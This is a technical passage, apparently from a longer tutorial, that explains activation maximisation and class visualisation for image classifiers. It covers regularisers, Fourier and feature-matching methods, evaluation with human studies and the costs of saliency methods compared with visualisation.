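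Suitable values of λ and η also depend on the pixel scale. Switching from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 255 multiplies ‖I‖² by 255², or 65,025. Getting the same picture then requires dividing λ by 65,025 and multiplying η by 65,025.

### Settings in later reimplementations

The 2013 paper gives no λ, step size or number of steps, so nobody can reproduce its pictures exactly from the text. Several public reimplementations give their own settings. *Visualising CNNs* applies the version in torchbearer, a software library for training networks, to GoogLeNet. *NetworkVisualization PyTorch*, an exercise from Stanford's CS231n course, uses the small network SqueezeNet. The *Appendix* to a set of online course notes uses VGG-16.

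| Reimplementation | Start | Penalty strength | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchbearer, default settings | Zero | 0.001 | 2 | 1,024 |
| torchbearer, GoogLeNet example | Zero | 0.001 | 2 | 10,000 |
| *NetworkVisualization PyTorch* | Random noise | 0.001 | 25 | 100 |
| *Appendix* | Random noise | 0.1 | 5 | 200 |

For a linear score, the CS231n settings would multiply the remaining distance by 0.95 at each step and cover more than 99% of it in 100 steps. The torchbearer defaults would multiply it by 0.996 at each step and cover nearly as much, 98%, in 1,024 steps.

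A λ of 0.001 is a very weak penalty for these networks. In the Gaussian interpretation, it means a standard deviation of about 22 for each pixel value, whereas the pixel values of normalised photographs stay roughly between −2 and 3. The CS231n exercise therefore also clips the values to the valid range after every step, and it blurs and shifts the image to make it more recognisable.

The 0.1 in the *Appendix* isn't comparable with the other values because its optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each pixel's step to the recent size of that pixel's gradient and shrinks the image separately. With these settings, AdamW halves every pixel value at each step before applying the gradient update.

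The torchbearer example reports that some shapes in its pictures resemble a lemon or a cup, but less clearly than in the 2013 paper. It attributes this to the simple penalty and objective, which make the method "highly sensitive to hyper-parameter choices". Another possible cause is that the library's code maximises exp(S_c) by default, although its documentation gives the 2013 objective, which uses S_c. The exponential would suit a network that outputs log-probabilities, because it would convert them to probabilities, but GoogLeNet outputs raw scores. The gradient of exp(S_c) is exp(S_c) times the gradient of the score, so at a score of 10 the first term of each step is 22,026 times as large as intended, while the penalty is unchanged. As the score rises, the penalty comes to have almost no effect.

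A later notebook of torchbearer's *Visualising CNNs* switches to VGG-16, with a 500 by 500 pixel image, a λ of 0.002 and only 128 steps. Anyone reusing published settings should check which quantity the code maximises and how it scales the pixels, then try several values of λ and η.

### Optimising the score or the posterior

Simonyan and colleagues maximise the class score rather than the posterior because the posterior can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. In the earlier example with scores of 5, 3 and 1, lowering the second score to 0 raises the first class's posterior from 0.87 to 0.98, though the image contains no more evidence for that class. They also tried maximising the posterior, found that the results were "not visually prominent", and took this to confirm their reasoning.

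The reasoning is sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because the posterior also has a very different scale. At the start, a typical class among 1,000 has a posterior of about 0.001. The posterior's gradient is proportional to the posterior, so the first steps are tiny. The penalty also becomes much more restrictive. A posterior can't exceed 1, so an image with λ‖I‖² above 1 would have a lower objective value than the zero image. With λ = 0.001, this limits the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image to a typical size of 0.08, or 8% of a standard deviation for a network with normalised inputs, so the picture would be very faint whatever it showed. The 2013 paper doesn't say whether λ or the step size changed for this comparison.

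Nguyen and colleagues also suspect that the poor results came from problems with the optimisation rather than from the other classes' scores. They report that maximising the logarithm of the posterior works well. Its gradient still includes terms for the other classes but isn't multiplied by the posterior, so it doesn't start out tiny.

Maximising the score for one class can also raise the scores of similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest, an African antelope. An image optimised for the "hartebeest" score is likely to raise the "impala" score too, sometimes even higher, because the two animals look alike. The image shows what raises the hartebeest score, but not what distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala. To show the difference, one can maximise the log posterior, or raise one score while lowering the other.

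### Activation maximisation in 2009

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named the general method activation maximisation and used it to study hidden units in deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders trained without class labels. They used 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, at 28 by 28 pixels, and 100,000 patches of natural images, at 12 by 12 pixels. They maximised a unit's total input before its sigmoid function, much as the 2013 paper maximises the score before softmax.

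Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm of the image, ‖x‖ = ρ, instead of using a penalty. After every gradient step they rescaled the image so that its norm equalled the average norm of the training examples. For a linear unit with weights w, this gives ρw/‖w‖, the same pattern as the penalty's w/(2λ) but with a contrast that doesn't depend on the size of the weights. The value of ρ comes directly from the data, whereas λ has to be found by trial and error. A penalty, however, lets the contrast depend on how much it raises the score. They also tried keeping digit pixels between 0 and 1, but this gave worse results.

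They ran the optimisation from nine random images per unit and kept the result with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern and reached similar maximum activations. Some third-layer patterns looked like distorted digits, and others, from the natural images, looked like corners. In a further test, the pattern found for one unit mostly excited that unit and not the others.

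But when the patches grew to 20 by 20 pixels, different starts ended at different patterns. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked before only because the data were simple. Nguyen and colleagues write that in modern networks, optimisations from different random images often converge to similar results. This is surprising because a colour photograph for an ImageNet network has several hundred times as many values as a 20-by-20 patch, so one would expect many local optima there too.

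Such agreement doesn't prove there is only one optimum. In the two-pixel example with λ = 2, every start with x₁ + x₂ below 0.5 leads to the same poor optimum at (0.25, 0). Random noise images may all lie in one such region, far from the images that would lead to a different optimum.

### What the published pictures show and what one start can hide

According to the caption in the 2013 paper, a single image captures different aspects of a class's appearance. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) treats this as a shortcoming, because recognisable fragments recur without forming a whole, such as several ostrich heads with no bodies. Nguyen and colleagues explain that each gradient step both strengthens existing fragments and draws new ones, and that the method can't separate the two.

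The squared penalty probably encourages this repetition. If each ostrich head adds to the score in proportion to its contrast, doubling the contrast of one head doubles its contribution but quadruples its penalty. Adding a second head at the original contrast doubles both. Several faint heads can therefore raise the score as much as one vivid head, with a smaller penalty. A picture with five heads doesn't imply that the network represents an ostrich as having five.

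A single picture can also mix versions of a class that never occur together. Bell peppers may be red, green or yellow, whole or cut, and alone or in a pile. Optimising an image for "bell pepper" from the zero image may push one part towards a red pepper and another towards a green one. Alternatively, the whole image may show one version and none of the others.

Nguyen and colleagues revealed more of these versions by changing the starting image. For each class, they grouped the roughly 1,300 training photographs into ten clusters by the activity they produced in the network's second-to-last layer. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre and started one optimisation from each average, with stronger regularisers than the 2013 penalty. For "movie theater", some resulting pictures showed rows of seats and others showed the outside of the building. For "grocery store", they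 included shelves of produce, a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park.

In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) started from a photograph of a deer without large antlers instead of a zero image. Using a VGG-16 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they changed the image to raise the score of each of eight classes in turn. From the results for "deer" and "horse", they concluded that antlers are important for "deer" and that the network might confuse the two animals when antlers are missing. Starting from a photograph can show what the network would add to a particular scene, but their conclusion rests on one photograph and a comparison by eye.

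When the optimisation starts from a photograph, the result is harder to interpret because its layout and colours may come from the photograph rather than from the network. A zero image introduces no such content, so it is a useful reference. Comparing each result with its starting image and with the result from the zero image helps to identify what the optimisation added.

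## Making class visualisations recognisable and testing what they show

An image can have a very high class score and still look like noise. The squared-norm penalty of the 2013 method doesn't prevent this, because it limits the total contrast of an image but not how the contrast is arranged. For example, the pixel rows (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) both have a squared norm of 8, although the first is a single edge between two flat areas and the second alternates at every pixel. Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would also leave the penalty unchanged.

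The penalty is especially weak against faint patterns that cover the whole image. Suppose the score is linear and its derivatives have an average size of 0.01. Moving each of the 150,528 values in an image by 0.05, in whichever direction raises the score, adds about 75 to the score but only about 0.4 to the penalty when λ = 0.001.

### Confident scores for unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, measured how confident a classifier can be about such images. They used a version of Krizhevsky's network and maximised the posterior, starting from the mean image plus a little noise. Gradient steps produced mostly unrecognisable images with a posterior of 99.99%. They then applied the squared-norm penalty by shrinking the image by 1% at every step, which made the images easier to recognise and lowered the average posterior only to 98.6%.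 The median posterior for real photographs that the network classified correctly was 86.7%.

They also produced high-scoring images without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutates images and keeps the ones that score best. When the algorithm mutated each pixel separately, the network's probability for the target class reached 99% for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. When it drew regular patterns from compact formulas, the median probability was 88%. A second network, with the same architecture but different initial weights, gave about 64% of these regular images the same label as the first. Two networks with different architectures agreed on 17–21% of them, far above the 0.1% expected by chance.

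This agreement suggests that the images don't depend only on quirks of one network. The "baseball" image, for example, had red stitching on a white background. A person wouldn't call it a baseball without being told, but stitching is a reasonable feature for a classifier to use.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the result by noting that a classifier only has to separate the classes from one another, so the region of image space it assigns to "baseball" may be far larger than the region that photographs of baseballs occupy. An optimiser that follows the score can end up deep inside the "baseball" region but far from the photographs. The remedies below try either to keep the optimiser closer to photographs or to change the network so that straying from them matters less.

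### Blurring and clipping

Gradient steps also seem to favour fine patterns over broad shapes. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) offer a tentative explanation. In the networks they examined, the first-layer filters for the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, and those for the finest edges averaged 5.4. For both to influence a later unit equally, the weights on the fine filters must be about 17 times as large. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so it sends larger changes to the fine patterns.

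Their remedy is to apply an operation r to the image after every gradient step:

I ← r(I + η∇S_c(I))

If r multiplies the image by a number slightly below 1, this is the squared-norm penalty again. They added three other operations.

One method is to apply a Gaussian blur repeatedly during the run. In one dimension, a simple blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. This removes the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, …) completely, halves the strength of a pattern that repeats every four pixels, and keeps 99% of one that repeats every 32. After ten blurs, only about 21% remains of a pattern that repeats every eight pixels, unless the gradient steps keep restoring it. The blur weakens the edges of objects as well as noise.

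The other two operations set some pixels to zero. Without them, the background fills with patterns that each add a little to the score, because nearly every pixel has a nonzero gradient. One operation zeroes the pixels with the smallest values. The other zeroes the pixels that contribute least to the score. It estimates each contribution by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient, because zeroing each pixel in turn would take too long.

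Yosinski and colleagues generated pictures with 300 random combinations of settings and chose four combinations that complemented one another. The combination they thought best on its own blurs the image every fourth step, shrinks pixel values by only 0.01% per step and doesn't clip any pixels, so its results are probably mostly due to the blur. They report that one can nearly always guess the class from a set of these pictures. However, they chose the settings by looking at the results, and for most classes they also selected the pictures they show. This favours pictures that match what people already expect the class to look like.

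### Total variation and random shifts

Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised rapid variation directly, in work on reconstructing photographs from a network's internal features. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(I) = Σ_ij |I(i+1, j) − I(i, j)| + |I(i, j+1) − I(i, j)|

Of the two rows of eight pixels at the start of this section, the one with a single edge has a total variation (TV) of 2 and the alternating one has a TV of 14. Each step of the loop now also subtracts a multiple of the gradient of TV.

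Penalising total variation preserves edges better than blurring does. A rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it takes one pixel or ten. If the penalty squared the differences between neighbouring pixels, the sharp edge would still add 1 but the gradual one would add only 0.1, so minimising it would favour smearing every edge.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced jitter in *Inceptionism*, the Google article behind the "DeepDream" pictures. Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each forward pass, so the image must keep its score at every shift. With a linear score w · I, the average gradient over many shifts is a blurred copy of w, so jitter smooths the gradient rather than the image. It should also reduce the regular patterns that pooling and stride leave in the gradient, because a shift of one pixel moves these patterns out of alignment.

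These techniques are still in use. *Hypersolid* (2026) reconstructs images from a network's features with a total variation penalty and shifts of up to 32 pixels. It enlarges the image in stages from 28 by 28 pixels to 224 by 224, so the broad layout forms before the image can hold fine detail. *SALVE* (2025) pads, shifts, scales and rotates the image at every step to visualise features inside a network.

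### Fragments and facets

Smoothing improves small areas of the picture but doesn't join the repeated fragments into one object. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues try to get a single object by smoothing heavily at first, which tends to produce one blurry shape in the middle. They then refine the picture, updating the central pixels more often than those at the edges. This works better, but it builds in photographers' habit of putting the subject in the centre.

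Their technique of starting from averaged training photographs can produce pictures that the network assigns to a different class. For some of the "grocery store" pictures, which resemble rows of fruit, the network's top label was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. An optimiser without regularisers would almost certainly have made "grocery store" the top label. The regularised pictures look more like the training photographs, including photographs that fit two classes, but they score lower for the chosen class.

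Other ways to get varied pictures include penalising similarity to an earlier result and maximising two classes at once. Maximising "piano" and "candle" together gave a candle on a piano. It isn't clear how different two pictures should be, so each method adds another setting to choose.

### Searching with an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) stopped optimising pixels altogether. They trained a generator network G to turn a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The loop then changes the code h to maximise

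S_c(G(h)) − R(h)

where R is a mild penalty that keeps the code within its usual range. The backward pass runs through the classifier to the image and on through the generator to the code, with both networks' weights fixed. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, so the search moves between images that the generator can draw.

The resulting pictures have much more natural colours and layouts than the earlier ones, but the generator can hide what the classifier responds to. For example, if the score is 2x₁ − x₂, optimising the pixels directly gives a picture proportional to (2, −1), which correctly shows that the second pixel should be dark. A generator that can only draw two equal pixels, (h, h), gets a score of 2h − h = h. The best it can do is brighten both pixels, which wrongly suggests that a brighter second pixel raises the score.

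There is some evidence that real generators are more flexible than this. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a classifier trained on images with the colour channels in the wrong order. Although the generator had learned from real ImageNet photographs, the visualisations showed the altered colours the classifier was trained on. The generator could also produce blurry and cut-up images. These tests rule out a generator that draws only normal photographs, but they don't show which parts of an ordinary-looking picture come from the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a powerful prior (an assumption about what images look like) may give misleading pictures.

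### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Another approach describes the image as a sum of waves, using the Fourier transform. Each wave has a frequency, a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, optimised the wave coefficients z instead of the pixels:

I = F⁻¹(w · z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, and w is a list of fixed weights, larger for low frequencies. The weights apply twice, when the gradient passes back to z and when z is turned into an image, so a wave with a weight of 0.1 changes 100 times more slowly than one with a weight of 1. Every image is still possible, but broad shapes appear first, and fine detail appears only if the gradient consistently points towards it. Olah and colleagues combined this with about a dozen random transformations at each step.

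This worked well on networks such as VGG but less well on later ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) visualised all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a vision transformer in this way. On average, the pictures had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do.

Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over natural images and optimises only the phases φ:

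I = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

The optimisation loop can shift each wave but can't change its magnitude. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of the squared magnitudes determines the squared norm of the image, so every MACO image has the same squared norm before any clipping. The constraint therefore controls the norm, as the 2013 penalty did, but without a λ to tune. It also fixes how the energy is divided among frequencies. It doesn't by itself make an image realistic, since random phases with the same magnitudes look like clouds. MACO adds only two random transformations, a crop and noise.

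Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 method on 500 class visualisations for each of three networks, using six other classifiers to label the pictures. For visualisations of a ResNet, the classifiers gave the intended label to 82–97% of the MACO pictures and 20–64% of those made with the 2017 method. For a standard vision transformer, the ranges were 48–84% for MACO and 25–62% for the 2017 method.

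They also removed parts of each method to see what they contributed. The table shows the results for FlexiViT, another vision transformer. The two distance measures compare the pictures with real photographs, and lower is more natural:

| Method | Distance from class photographs | FID (distance between sets of images) | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| MACO, no transparency or crops | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
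| MACO, no transparency, crops or noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method of 2017 | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier method, no transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

With both methods, removing the transformations raises the class scores but makes the pictures look less natural. The most natural pictures therefore don't get the highest scores, which makes it hard to call them the network's ideal images of a class.

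MACO remains a common choice. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to visualise the neurons that contribute to a prediction before describing them in words.

### Changing the network instead of the image

Santurkar and colleagues (2019) optimised images for an adversarially trained classifier in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) reproduces some of their class pictures and says that each began as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution fitted to training photographs. They used projected gradient descent, which moves the image back whenever it goes beyond a set distance from its starting point.

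In the linear example at the start of this section, small coordinated changes to many pixels added 75 to the score. An adversarially trained network is largely insensitive to such changes, so the optimiser has to make larger, more visible ones. Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns are less common in visualisations of adversarially robust networks.

This approach avoids a strong prior during the optimisation, but it can't explain an ordinary classifier that is already in use, because the picture shows what a differently trained network responds to. The starting image also affects the result, since a Gaussian fitted to photographs of a class can already contain typical colours and a rough layout, such as green below and blue above.

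### Matching the features of real photographs

The largest measured gains from 2025 come from a method that no longer maximises the class score. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, instead make a picture whose internal features are distributed like those of real photographs. For a class visualisation, the steps are:

1. Choose some photographs of the class at random.
2. Run them through the network and record each channel's activations in a few layers.
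3. Sort each channel's activations by size and average the sorted lists over the photographs.
4. Sort the generated image's activations in the same way.
5. Change the image to reduce the squared differences between the two lists.

Suppose a channel that detects ostrich heads has four positions. In the photographs, its sorted activations average (0, 0, 1, 6), which is typical of a single head. In the generated image, the activations are (4, 5, 3, 2), as if there were faint heads everywhere. Matching by rank gives these positions the targets (1, 6, 0, 0). The loop therefore strengthens the strongest head and removes most of the rest, whereas maximising the score would tend to strengthen them all.

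Görgün and colleagues tested whether CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, could name the class in each picture. These are the percentages it got right on the first guess:

| Network visualised | Fourier method | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | – | 63.5 | 65.7 |
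| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | – | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | – | 56.0 | 65.8 |

DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses feature statistics. A VITAL class picture takes about 40 seconds to generate, compared with 23–28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. All the methods, including VITAL, have trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

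The improvement is very large, but the MACO figures look surprisingly low. In the comparison with VITAL, ResNet50 gave the intended label to only 29% of its own MACO pictures, whereas in Fel and colleagues' tests other classifiers recognised at least 82% of the MACO pictures for a different ResNet. Part of this gap may come from the settings, since Fel and colleagues made pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and the later comparison used 224 by 224.

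It is also unclear how much we can learn about the network from the CLIP test. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised the VITAL pictures more often than real photographs. This shows that the pictures are typical of their classes, which is unsurprising because their target features came from photographs of those classes. A network may compute a feature, such as grass texture, without using it to recognise an ostrich. If most of the ostrich photographs contain grass, matching their features will produce grass in the picture anyway.

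Görgün and colleagues address this problem for units inside the network by multiplying each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit. In one example, this removed background features from the visualisation of an ear detector. The visualisation depends on the relevance method, which is a form of attribution.

### How much of the picture comes from the network

All these methods need a prior strong enough to make the pictures interpretable, but a strong prior may shape the pictures more than the network does.

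The main argument for strong priors is that an image optimised without them may be irrelevant to how the network handles photographs. For example, suppose the score is x₁ + 10x₂, and that across photographs x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ only 0.01. The 2013 penalty gives a picture proportional to (1, 10), which is dominated by x₂, even though x₂ changes the score by only about 0.1 across real photographs and x₁ changes it by about 1.

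A better prior would penalise each value relative to its normal variation. The best image is then proportional to the variance times the weight, which gives (1, 0.001). Haufe and colleagues apply the same correction to the weights of linear models. The picture now shows x₁, which is what we want for understanding ordinary predictions. But x₂ has almost disappeared, even though it accounts for a tenth as much variation in the score as x₁, and anyone who can edit an input image could change the answer by changing x₂.

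Which picture is better depends on whether the aim is to find out what drives predictions for ordinary photographs or to find weaknesses. Keeping the search near photographs makes sense only for the first aim. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation might have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, and that their own measures would then score it worse.

Running the same method on a network with random weights gives some idea of how much of a picture comes from the prior. Anything that still looks like an ostrich can't come from what the classifier learned. Comparing pictures made with weak and strong regularisers also helps, because details that appear in both are less likely to come from one particular prior.

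### Testing the pictures on people

A visualisation that explains a network should help people predict what the network will do. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) designed a test of this, and Fel and colleagues followed it. Participants see visualisations for one unit, then two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different part of each. They have to choose the copy that activates the unit more strongly.

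Fel and colleagues ran this test online with 174 people, using class units from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Each participant saw pictures from the 2017 Fourier method, MACO pictures with or without a mask that fades out unimportant areas, or no visualisations. Both MACO groups made the correct choice significantly more often than the Fourier group. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than the group without visualisations, and the mask made no significant difference. The vision transformer was the hardest network to predict.

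The result doesn't show why MACO helped. Someone who recognises a shark in the visualisation can guess that covering the shark will lower the score, without learning anything about how the network identifies sharks. A group that saw only the word "shark" would have helped to show whether participants learned something about the network or only recognised the class.

The study also had no group that saw real photographs with high activations, the obvious alternative to synthetic pictures. Borowski and colleagues (2020) compared the two by asking people to predict activations from either natural or synthetic examples. The natural examples were more useful, and Fel and colleagues cite this kind of result as a prominent criticism of feature visualisation. Borowski and colleagues tested the older Fourier pictures, so their result doesn't show how MACO or VITAL would compare with photographs.

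The user study by Görgün and colleagues had 58 participants and three tasks. In the first two, people rated how well pictures matched a class name and how well pictures of internal units matched photographs that activate those units. In the third, which was the most demanding, they described a picture in their own words without knowing its class, and a language model measured how close each description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, and even its weaker pictures scored about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the other methods' weaker pictures. People can evidently tell what VITAL pictures depict, but the study didn't ask them to predict the network's output.

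### Testing the pictures on the network

Another check is whether the network processes a visualisation in much the same way as photographs of the same class. Görgün and colleagues compared the activations in ResNet50's second-to-last layer for visualisations and photographs of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The Fourier method's pictures of all five breeds landed at nearly the same point, far from every cluster. DeepInversion's pictures fell in the right clusters, but a person could hardly recognise a dog in them. VITAL's fell near the cluster centres, as expected from a method that matches features.

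A visualisation that lands in the right cluster near the end of the network may still be processed differently from natural images in the earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary networks process visualisations very differently from natural images. A network can also be built so that its visualisations show patterns unrelated to how it processes natural images.

The safest use of a visualisation is therefore to suggest something that one can test on real inputs. Nguyen and colleagues give two examples in their survey. In the first, videos synthesised for a network that recognises activities looked like unrelated frames, which suggested that the network ignores frame order. When the researchers shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top labels stayed much the same. In the second, they synthesised images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting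 on a branch", and got branches with no birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

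## Choosing between the methods by cost and purpose

Saliency maps, class visualisations and most of their variants repeat one operation, a forward pass through the network followed by a backward pass to the pixels. The number of these forward-backward pairs gives a rough measure of what each method costs:

| Output | Pairs | Can the pairs run at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency map | 1 | Only one is needed |
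| Ten-crop saliency map | 10 | Yes |
| SmoothGrad map with 50 noisy copies | 50 | Yes |
| Class visualisation with 500 steps | 500 | No |

The 500 steps are only an illustration, since the published settings range from 100 to 10,000.

### What one pair costs

Computing an input gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, which together need about as much computation as two forward passes. In a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the forward pass does 16.8 million multiplications, one for each weight. The backward pass to the layer's inputs uses each weight once more, so it does another 16.8 million. Training also needs the gradient for every weight, which takes a further 16.8 million. The three counts are also equal in convolutional layers, and the other layers add little, so a training step needs about as much computation per image as three forward passes. Some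 software computes the weight gradients by default, so it is worth switching them off when only the input gradient is needed.

The backward pass also needs more memory. During a forward pass, the computer can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but to compute a gradient it has to keep information from every layer. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports peak memory use on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. A method that uses only forward passes needed 13.4 GB. A gradient-based method, IGOS++, needed 93.9 GB, or 18.9 GB with memory-saving settings such as frozen weights and smaller images.

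If ten crops or 50 noisy copies fit in memory, they can go through the network as one batch, which takes much less time than running them separately. If they don't fit, smaller batches give the same map. The steps of a class visualisation have to run in order because each starts from the image the previous one produced. However, a batch can hold the images for several classes, so that each step updates them all.

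Published run times are harder to compare than pass counts, because the hardware and networks differ. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM took 10 seconds for 210 photographs with a ResNet-50, or about 0.05 seconds each. A plain gradient should take at most about twice as long, since its backward pass continues to the pixels. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) reports 2.3 seconds for a SmoothGrad map, but for a video network. Görgün and colleagues report 23–28 seconds for a MACO class picture, several hundred times the Grad-CAM time per photograph.

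### Cost per class and cost per image

A class visualisation takes more computation than a saliency map, but it is made once per class rather than once per image. At 500 steps, one visualisation takes as many forward-backward pairs as 500 plain maps, 50 ten-crop maps or ten SmoothGrad maps. Visualising all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 500,000 pairs, the same number as making ten-crop maps for 50,000 photographs, the size of the ImageNet validation set.

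The comparison leaves out failed attempts. Trying five combinations of λ and step size for every class raises the total to 2.5 million pairs, whereas a plain saliency map has no such settings to tune.

For large collections of images, the time each map takes can decide which methods are practical. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues note in *Saliency Cards* (2022) that summarising a model's behaviour over a whole dataset can take hundreds of thousands of maps. At 0.05 seconds each, 100,000 maps take about 80 minutes. RISE, described below, took about 13 seconds per photograph on the same hardware as Grad-CAM, so it would need 15 days for the same number of maps.

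### Matching the method to the task

**Explaining one error.** Suppose a network labels a photograph of a husky "wolf". A saliency map for the difference between the wolf and husky scores shows where small changes to the photograph would most affect the choice, which gives a short list of regions to edit. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. A class visualisation of "wolf" can't show what went wrong because it doesn't depend on the photograph.

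Plain maps are usually enough for screening a dataset, because nobody will look at most of them. For example, one can compute the share of each image's saliency that falls in its corners, then inspect the images with the largest shares. A sum over thousands of pixels is much less noisy than a single pixel, so crop averaging or SmoothGrad is often not worth the extra computation.

A class visualisation is a good start when looking for a spurious cue across a class, because it needs no photographs and no guess about where the cue might be. A saliency map can highlight a watermark that someone already suspects, but a person looking through hundreds of maps may not notice what the bright patches have in common.

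Saliency maps for the same photographs show where two networks differ in sensitivity, but only the pixel rankings are comparable. If one network's scores are all twice as large as the other's, its gradients are also twice as large, and its class visualisations need twice the λ to produce the same pictures. Training the same network twice can also produce different maps, so training a second copy of one network from different initial weights shows how much difference to expect by chance.

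Sometimes the choice depends on access to the model. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine users of saliency methods. One was a computational biologist who uses proprietary models through a website that returns only predictions, so neither gradient method is possible. A radiologist worried about methods that give a different map on each run and about settings that a software vendor might choose badly. The plain gradient has neither problem, which is a reason to use it as a reference even when another method gives clearer maps.

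### From a suspected cue to a test

Class visualisations, saliency maps and edited photographs work well in sequence. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev and colleagues found that pictures optimised for "dumbbell" also contained a muscular arm holding the weight. This suggests that the network treats arms as evidence for dumbbells, which one could test with saliency maps and edited photographs.

The first step is to check that the arm isn't an accident of one run. Eight visualisations with different starting images and regularisers take 4,000 pairs. Suppose arms appear in seven of the eight.

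The next step is to compute plain saliency maps for 100 photographs of people holding dumbbells. On average, the arms cover 20% of the image and receive 35% of the gradient magnitude, so arm pixels are about twice as bright as other pixels. The network's score is therefore sensitive to the arms in real photographs too. The test then edits 20 photographs chosen at random, because editing only those with the highest share of gradient on the arms would probably exaggerate the effect.

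Each of these photographs gets two edited versions. One replaces the arm with background and leaves the dumbbell in place. The other replaces a patch of background of the same size and shape, to measure the effect of editing itself. The average "dumbbell" scores are:

| Version | Class score |
|---|---|
| Original | 12.0 |
| Arm replaced | 9.1 |
| Background patch replaced | 11.6 |

Removing the arm lowers the score by 2.9, and the control edit lowers it by 0.4, so about 2.5 points are due to the arm. The practical effect depends on the other classes' scores. If the next-highest class scores 7, the network still classifies the image as "dumbbell". A third edit, which removes the dumbbell and keeps the arm, would show whether an arm alone is enough for that classification.

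The visualisations show only that pictures containing both arms and weights score highly, and the maps show only that slight changes to the arm pixels would alter the score. Neither measures what happens when the arm is missing, so the edits are needed as well. If the two edited versions had scored the same, the arms in the visualisations might have come from the regulariser. The bright arm pixels in the maps might have been cancelling noise or marking places where dumbbells appear in other photographs.

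Testing the edits takes only 60 forward passes, but preparing convincing photographs is slow. Repeating the test with a different replacement for the arm is worthwhile because the network may react to traces of the editing.

### Occlusion and search

*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes occlusion as moving a rectangle across the photograph and recording how the network's confidence changes at each position. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 224-by-224 image in steps of 16 pixels takes 13 × 13 = 169 forward passes, about as much computation as 85 plain saliency maps. Halving the step raises the number of passes to 625.

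Occlusion takes more computation than the gradient, but it measures a real change in the output and works without access to the gradient. However, the result depends on the size and colour of the rectangle and, like the gradient, occlusion can miss redundant evidence such as a cat's two ears.

RISE hides many random parts of the image at once and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. Some masks hide separate features together, such as both ears, so RISE can detect evidence that occlusion misses. It needs thousands of forward passes. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) reports about 5 seconds for 3,000 masks on networks that play video games, while *SESS* (2022) reports more than 38 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a different graphics card.

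Search-based attribution looks for the regions that together support the answer. Gu and colleagues divide each photograph into 64 regions. Their baseline is a greedy search that starts from a blank image and repeatedly adds the region that raises the class probability most, until every region has a rank. This requires comparing 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 candidates. The search took about 4,080 forward passes per image, probably because it also scores each image with the chosen regions removed.

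A greedy search can miss regions that are useful only in combination, and there are 4.4 billion ways to choose eight regions out of 64. Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, samples these combinations:

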